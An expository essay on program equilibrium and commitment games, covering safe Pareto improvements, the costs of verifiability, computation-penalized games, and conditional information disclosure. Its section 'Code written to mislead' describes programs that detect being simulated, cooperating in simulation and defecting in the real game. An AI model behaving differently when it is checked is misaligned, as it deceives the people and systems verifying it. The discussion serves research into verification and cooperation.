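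Safe Pareto improvements are conditional commitments that change what the agents do so that everyone is sure to be better off than by default. They don't require the agents to agree on how to divide the resource. For example, both successors could keep demanding 60 units but add a clause that if the demands clash and the other has this clause too, each takes 20 units and nobody fights. Without the clause, both would get 0. CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies how far such changes can help programs in games like Chicken.

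The improvement is certain only if the clause doesn't change the agents' demands. With the numbers above, locking in is less risky when a clash brings 20 units instead of 0. If the agents adjust to this, each locks in a third of the time instead of a fifth, and their average falls from 48 units to about 46.7. A program could try to prevent this by applying the clause only to opponents that would have demanded 60 anyway. But that depends on what the opponent's author would have written without the clause, which may not be clear from the opponent's code.

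## What does an agent give up by being easy to verify?

An agent that hands its decision to a short program becomes easy to predict, but it loses whatever its own judgment would have added. A sophisticated agent can adapt better to changing conditions, distinguish more finely between opponents and keep its information private. But if its partners cooperate only with programs they can verify, it may lose more from their defections than it gains from these abilities.

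PrudentBot can earn more points than DupocBot by drawing finer distinctions between opponents. It gets 5 points against CooperateBot, where DupocBot gets 3, so if a tenth of all opponents were CooperateBots, PrudentBot would gain an average of 0.2 points a game. However, nobody knows whether a PrudentBot with a limited proof budget would still cooperate with DupocBot. If it wouldn't, it would get 1 point instead of 3 in each of those games, and it would lose the whole gain if there were as many DupocBots as CooperateBots.

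### How many partners an agent can afford to lose

In an invented example, mutual cooperation pays 3 points and mutual defection pays 1. A simple agent that every partner can verify gets 3 points per encounter. A more sophisticated agent earns an extra 0.5 points in every encounter, but only a share q of its partners can verify it. It and the other partners defect against each other. Its average is 1 + 2q + 0.5 points per encounter, which is more than 3 only if q is above 0.75.

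| Partners that can verify the sophisticated agent | Its average points | Difference from the simple agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| 90% | 3.3 | +0.3 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | −0.5 |

More generally, let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection and s the gain from sophistication. A sophisticated agent does better than an easily verified one if P + (R − P)q + s > R, which means that q > 1 − s/(R − P). The share of partners that cannot verify it must therefore be less than s/(R − P), which is a quarter in this example. If s is larger than R − P, the sophisticated agent does better even if nobody can verify it.

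The threshold depends on when the extra ability is useful. If it adds 0.5 points only in encounters where both sides cooperate, the average is 3.5q + (1 − q), and q has to be above 0.8.

A certificate could let every partner verify the agent, restoring q to 1. If it lowers the agent's payoff by c points per encounter, the sophisticated agent gets 3.5 − c. The certificate is worthwhile only if c is below 0.5, since otherwise the simple agent does better, and also below 2(1 − q), since otherwise the agent loses less by accepting the defections. The limit is therefore 0.2 points when 90 percent of partners can already verify the agent, and 0.5 when only 60 percent can. A proof that takes a lot of work may still be worthwhile for an agent that uses it often, since a proof that takes 200 points to find uses only 0.2 points per encounter over 1,000 encounters.

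### Games in which thinking costs something

Standard game theory ignores the time and effort that computation takes. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, show why this can be unrealistic. In their example, a player sees a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or take $1 for not answering. A right answer wins $2 and a wrong one loses $1,000. If computation took no time or effort, the player should always work out the answer, but most people would take the dollar if the number were large enough.

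In their model, each player chooses a machine, which receives the player's private information and returns an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine on each input, such as its running time, its memory use or the length of its program. A player's payoff can depend on everyone's private information, actions and complexity. An equilibrium is a set of machines from which no player gains by switching. The model assumes that players know how complexity affects their payoffs, and that working out which machine is best doesn't lower those payoffs.

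Even a small penalty for randomizing can leave a game with no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the usual equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Suppose that a player loses 2 points for choosing at random and 1 point for playing a fixed move. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move scores at least as well as randomizing before the deduction and loses fewer points, so neither player randomizes. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one can gain by switching, so the game has no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show that an equilibrium must exist if randomizing carries no penalty and some technical conditions hold.

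Penalizing the use of memory can also support cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, the best reply to tit-for-tat is normally to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This requires counting rounds, which takes memory. Halpern and Pass use payoffs of 5, 3, −3 and −5, so the final defection gains 2 points. If each round counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, this gain is worth about 0.01 points at the start of a 50-round match. If the penalty for the memory needed to count rounds is larger than that, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself.

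Rubinstein's preference for machines with fewer states instead hurt conditional cooperators, because players could save a state by dropping their ability to retaliate. In Halpern and Pass's version, each player receives the opponent's last move as an input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory and always cooperating is no simpler. Whether a penalty for complexity helps conditional cooperators thus depends on what counts as complexity.

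The machines in the repeated games don't read each other's code, but the same reasoning applies to a program that does. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, and the players cooperate only if the reader checks the other program and it passes. If the reader expects 40 percent of programs to pass, checking raises its average payoff by 0.8 points. If the effort of checking outweighs that gain, the reader does better to defect immediately. A cooperative program that would have passed then loses 2 points because most of the other programs would have failed.

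### When payoffs shrink with running time

Fortnow applies a similar penalty to programs that do read each other. If a program takes t steps to choose its move, its payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly below 1. A program that never halts gets 0. The penalty depends only on a program's own running time, but a program that simulates a slow opponent becomes slow too.

Fortnow suggests a δ about one trillionth below 1, which reduces a payoff of 3 points to 2.997 after a billion steps and to 1.10 after a trillion. A program that takes more than about 1.1 trillion steps to cooperate would have done better to defect at the start for 1 point. DupocBot's alphabetical search through 10¹⁰⁰ texts would leave it with almost no payoff, even if it found its proof.

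Sophistication can also hurt a player in chess. Suppose a win is worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss 1. Searching the whole game for perfect play would take so long that a player would do better to resign at once. Fortnow expects equilibrium play to look more like what people and computers do, which is to search a few moves ahead and estimate the rest, but doesn't prove this.

The main theorem is more encouraging for cooperation. It covers games without negative payoffs in which each player can get more than the minimum the opponent's best fixed punishment allows. If δ is close enough to 1, an equilibrium can come as close as one likes to any outcome that gives both players at least this minimum on average.

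The programs in the proof compare texts much as CliqueBot does, but each player also includes random digits in their program's text. These digits work as a shared coin toss. In the simplest case, each program contains a 0 or a 1, and the programs do one thing if the two digits match and another if they differ. Neither player can influence the result, because the other's digit is random. If the rest of the opponent's text differs from the standard text, the program simulates the opponent and punishes it. In equilibrium both players submit the standard text, so neither program has to run the simulation.

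An agreement that depends on the players reading each other's programs works only if both have something to gain from reading. Fortnow gives an example in which one player can always get 1 point, the most the game offers it, by making a particular move. An agreement could bring the other player 3 points on average, but the first player would have to spend time reading the other program and would still get at most 1. It does better to make its safe move immediately, so the agreement fails.

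These results favor code that a reader can identify or check quickly. A reader could also save time by trying the most likely proofs first, but those are harder to guess when the code is unfamiliar. Critch and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between flexibility in writing the programs and speed in verifying them. They conjecture that, with a good search method, two DupocBots could already cooperate on an ordinary computer, and ask how different the two programs could be and still cooperate.

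### What readable code gives away

Code can reveal facts that weaken its owner's bargaining position. For example, a seller's program might accept any price of at least $60 for an item worth $100 to the buyer. A buyer who can't read the program might offer $80, but one who can will offer $60. The trade goes ahead either way, but the seller gets $20 less when the buyer can read the program.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers a general form of this problem from economics, in which one party sets the terms of a deal and learns the other side's private information. That party will choose terms that leave the other side only just willing to take part. Even when the other side can choose whether to reveal evidence, in some equilibria it does worse than if it had none.

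When one side's gain is the other's loss, secrecy is the obvious choice. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld points out that traders don't want competitors to know how their trading programs work. In auctions, often only the organizer is transparent, publishing the algorithm that picks the winner.

Sometimes an agent has to hide very little. Halpern and Pass consider a tennis player who wants to serve left or right unpredictably. The player can use a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random to anyone with limited computing power. An opponent won't try to predict the serves if doing so takes too much computation. The generator's code can be public as long as the seed stays secret.

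Some cooperation depends on players not understanding each other. Two copies of CupodBot cooperate when their proof budgets are too small to prove anything, but with large budgets both defect, and each gets 1 point instead of 3. Critch and colleagues warn that cooperation between institutions could break down in the same way when they open themselves to inspection. They suggest that an institution first consider adopting a policy closer to DupocBot's, under which it cooperates once it knows that the other side will.

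### Revealing information on conditions

An agent can reveal private information to some agents and withhold it from others. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that reveal such information only to agents with suitable commitments.

In their example, two countries dispute some territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and country 2 accepts it or goes to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would benefit from a surprise attack on the right place, but the harm from attacking the wrong one would be greater, so it won't attack without knowing where the weak point is. Inspectors could confirm that country 2's army is strong, but they would also find the weak point.

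This can lead to war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the territory is worth 1 point and that each side loses 0.1 points if they fight, whoever wins. A strong country 2 would win 80 percent of the time, so it accepts no less than 0.7. A weak one would win 40 percent of the time, so it accepts no less than 0.3. If country 1 thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that country 2 is strong, it offers 0.3, because that gives it 0.58 points on average, while offering 0.7 would leave it with 0.3. A strong country 2 rejects the low offer and fights.

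Suppose also that a successful surprise attack gains country 1 another 0.1 and costs country 2 0.2. If country 2 is strong, the possible results are:

| What country 2 does | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses inspection and goes to war | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Allows inspection without conditions | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Allows inspection in return for 0.8 of the territory and no attack | 0.2 | 0.8 |

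Country 2 prefers war to unconditional inspection, but both countries prefer the conditional agreement to war. The agreement requires country 1 to commit before it learns where the weak point is, because once it knows, it would rather attack.

In the general model, each player submits a device that determines what to reveal and how to act, depending on the other players' devices. If all the devices match an agreed set, they share the players' information and carry out the agreed actions. If one player submits a different device, the other devices punish that player and reveal nothing to them. Players can withhold information but can't lie about it.

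DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could secure against this punishment. These always include efficient outcomes, where no player could do better without another doing worse. In earlier models without verifiable disclosure, an agreement also had to give players no reason to lie about their information, which ruled out some efficient outcomes.

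These devices share CliqueBot's weakness of cooperating only with an exact set of counterparts. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program that simulates the others to check whether they will reveal their information and cooperate. Like Oesterheld's simulating program, it has a small probability of doing both itself without further checks. An opponent can exploit this only slightly. If the highest payoff in the game is 5, DiGiovanni and Clifton's bound on what a player could gain by switching programs is about 0.10 points when the probability is 1 percent and about 0.54 when it is 5 percent.

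A practical difficulty is that the source code may contain the private information. An author could keep that information in a separate module and show opponents only the code that makes decisions. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only the actions and information that the agents' commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it.

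Both methods require developers to agree on much in advance. In a neural network, the commitments may be spread across the weights, where an independently trained agent can't find them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different implementations may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that no existing institution or AI system meets their assumptions, and offer the model as an ideal to work toward.

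### Code written to mislead

When readers reward code that looks cooperative, its authors have a reason to fake cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments and argues that commitments based on reading code need practical safeguards.

A program that can detect when it is being simulated can also deceive a reader that runs it, by cooperating in the simulation and defecting in the actual game. DiGiovanni and Clifton's design therefore gives programs no information about how deep they are in a chain of simulations.

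Deceptive programs also harm honest ones that are hard to read. Suppose a reader can't tell the two apart. It gets 3 points by cooperating with an honest program and 0 by cooperating with a deceptive one. If it defects against all of them, it gets 1 point from each, because the honest programs defect in return. Cooperating is therefore better as long as less than two-thirds of the programs are deceptive. But a deceptive program then gets 5 points where an honest one gets 3, so authors have a reason to switch to deception until the reader stops cooperating with programs it can't verify. The remaining honest authors then have to simplify their programs or supply certificates to get its cooperation.

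### Better readers and more complicated agents

One objection is that simple code matters only while readers struggle to understand complicated code. Language models already judge most ordinary strategies correctly, and as they improve, an agent might be understood however complicated its code is.

The progress that produces better readers also produces more complicated agents. In Fortnow's model, if a computer is 100 times as fast, each step of a check reduces the reader's payoff by about a hundredth as much. But if new programs also take 100 times as many steps to check, the reader is no better off.

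As partners become able to verify longer programs, programmers may even choose to write programs so much longer that no larger share of partners can verify them. Suppose that the longest program a partner can verify is spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 lines, so that three-quarters of partners can verify a program of 250 lines. A program of 125 lines earns no bonus for its length, but each doubling beyond that adds 0.35 points per encounter. Verified programs get 3 points as before, and others get 1. The table compares this with a case in which every partner can verify programs twice as long. These numbers are again only an illustration.

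| Length of the program | Average points, limits up to 1,000 lines | Average points, limits up to 2,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 125 lines | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| 250 lines | 2.85 | 3.10 |
| 500 lines | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| 1,000 lines | 2.05 | 3.05 |

When partners get better at reading code, the best of these program lengths rises from 250 lines to 500. The agent becomes more capable and scores higher, but a quarter of its partners still can't verify the program, so the share that can trust it doesn't grow.

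Whether readers can keep up with the programs they have to read depends on how much a program's author gains from extra complexity. If each doubling of complexity adds less than the one before, readers gradually catch up, and if each adds more, they fall further behind. This probably differs between tasks. When language models wrote programs for each other, their code became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma and mostly more complicated in the Coin Game. Nobody seems to have measured whether readers are improving faster than the agents they have to read.

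Average progress also may not reach the weakest readers. An agent that deals with many partners may have to satisfy some with old models, slow computers or little time. In the first example, the sophisticated agent loses its whole advantage if a quarter of its partners can't verify its code.

The race matters less when a small certified program can control the decision to cooperate. But if that decision requires judgment that nobody can put into a short rule, readers still have to understand the complicated part.
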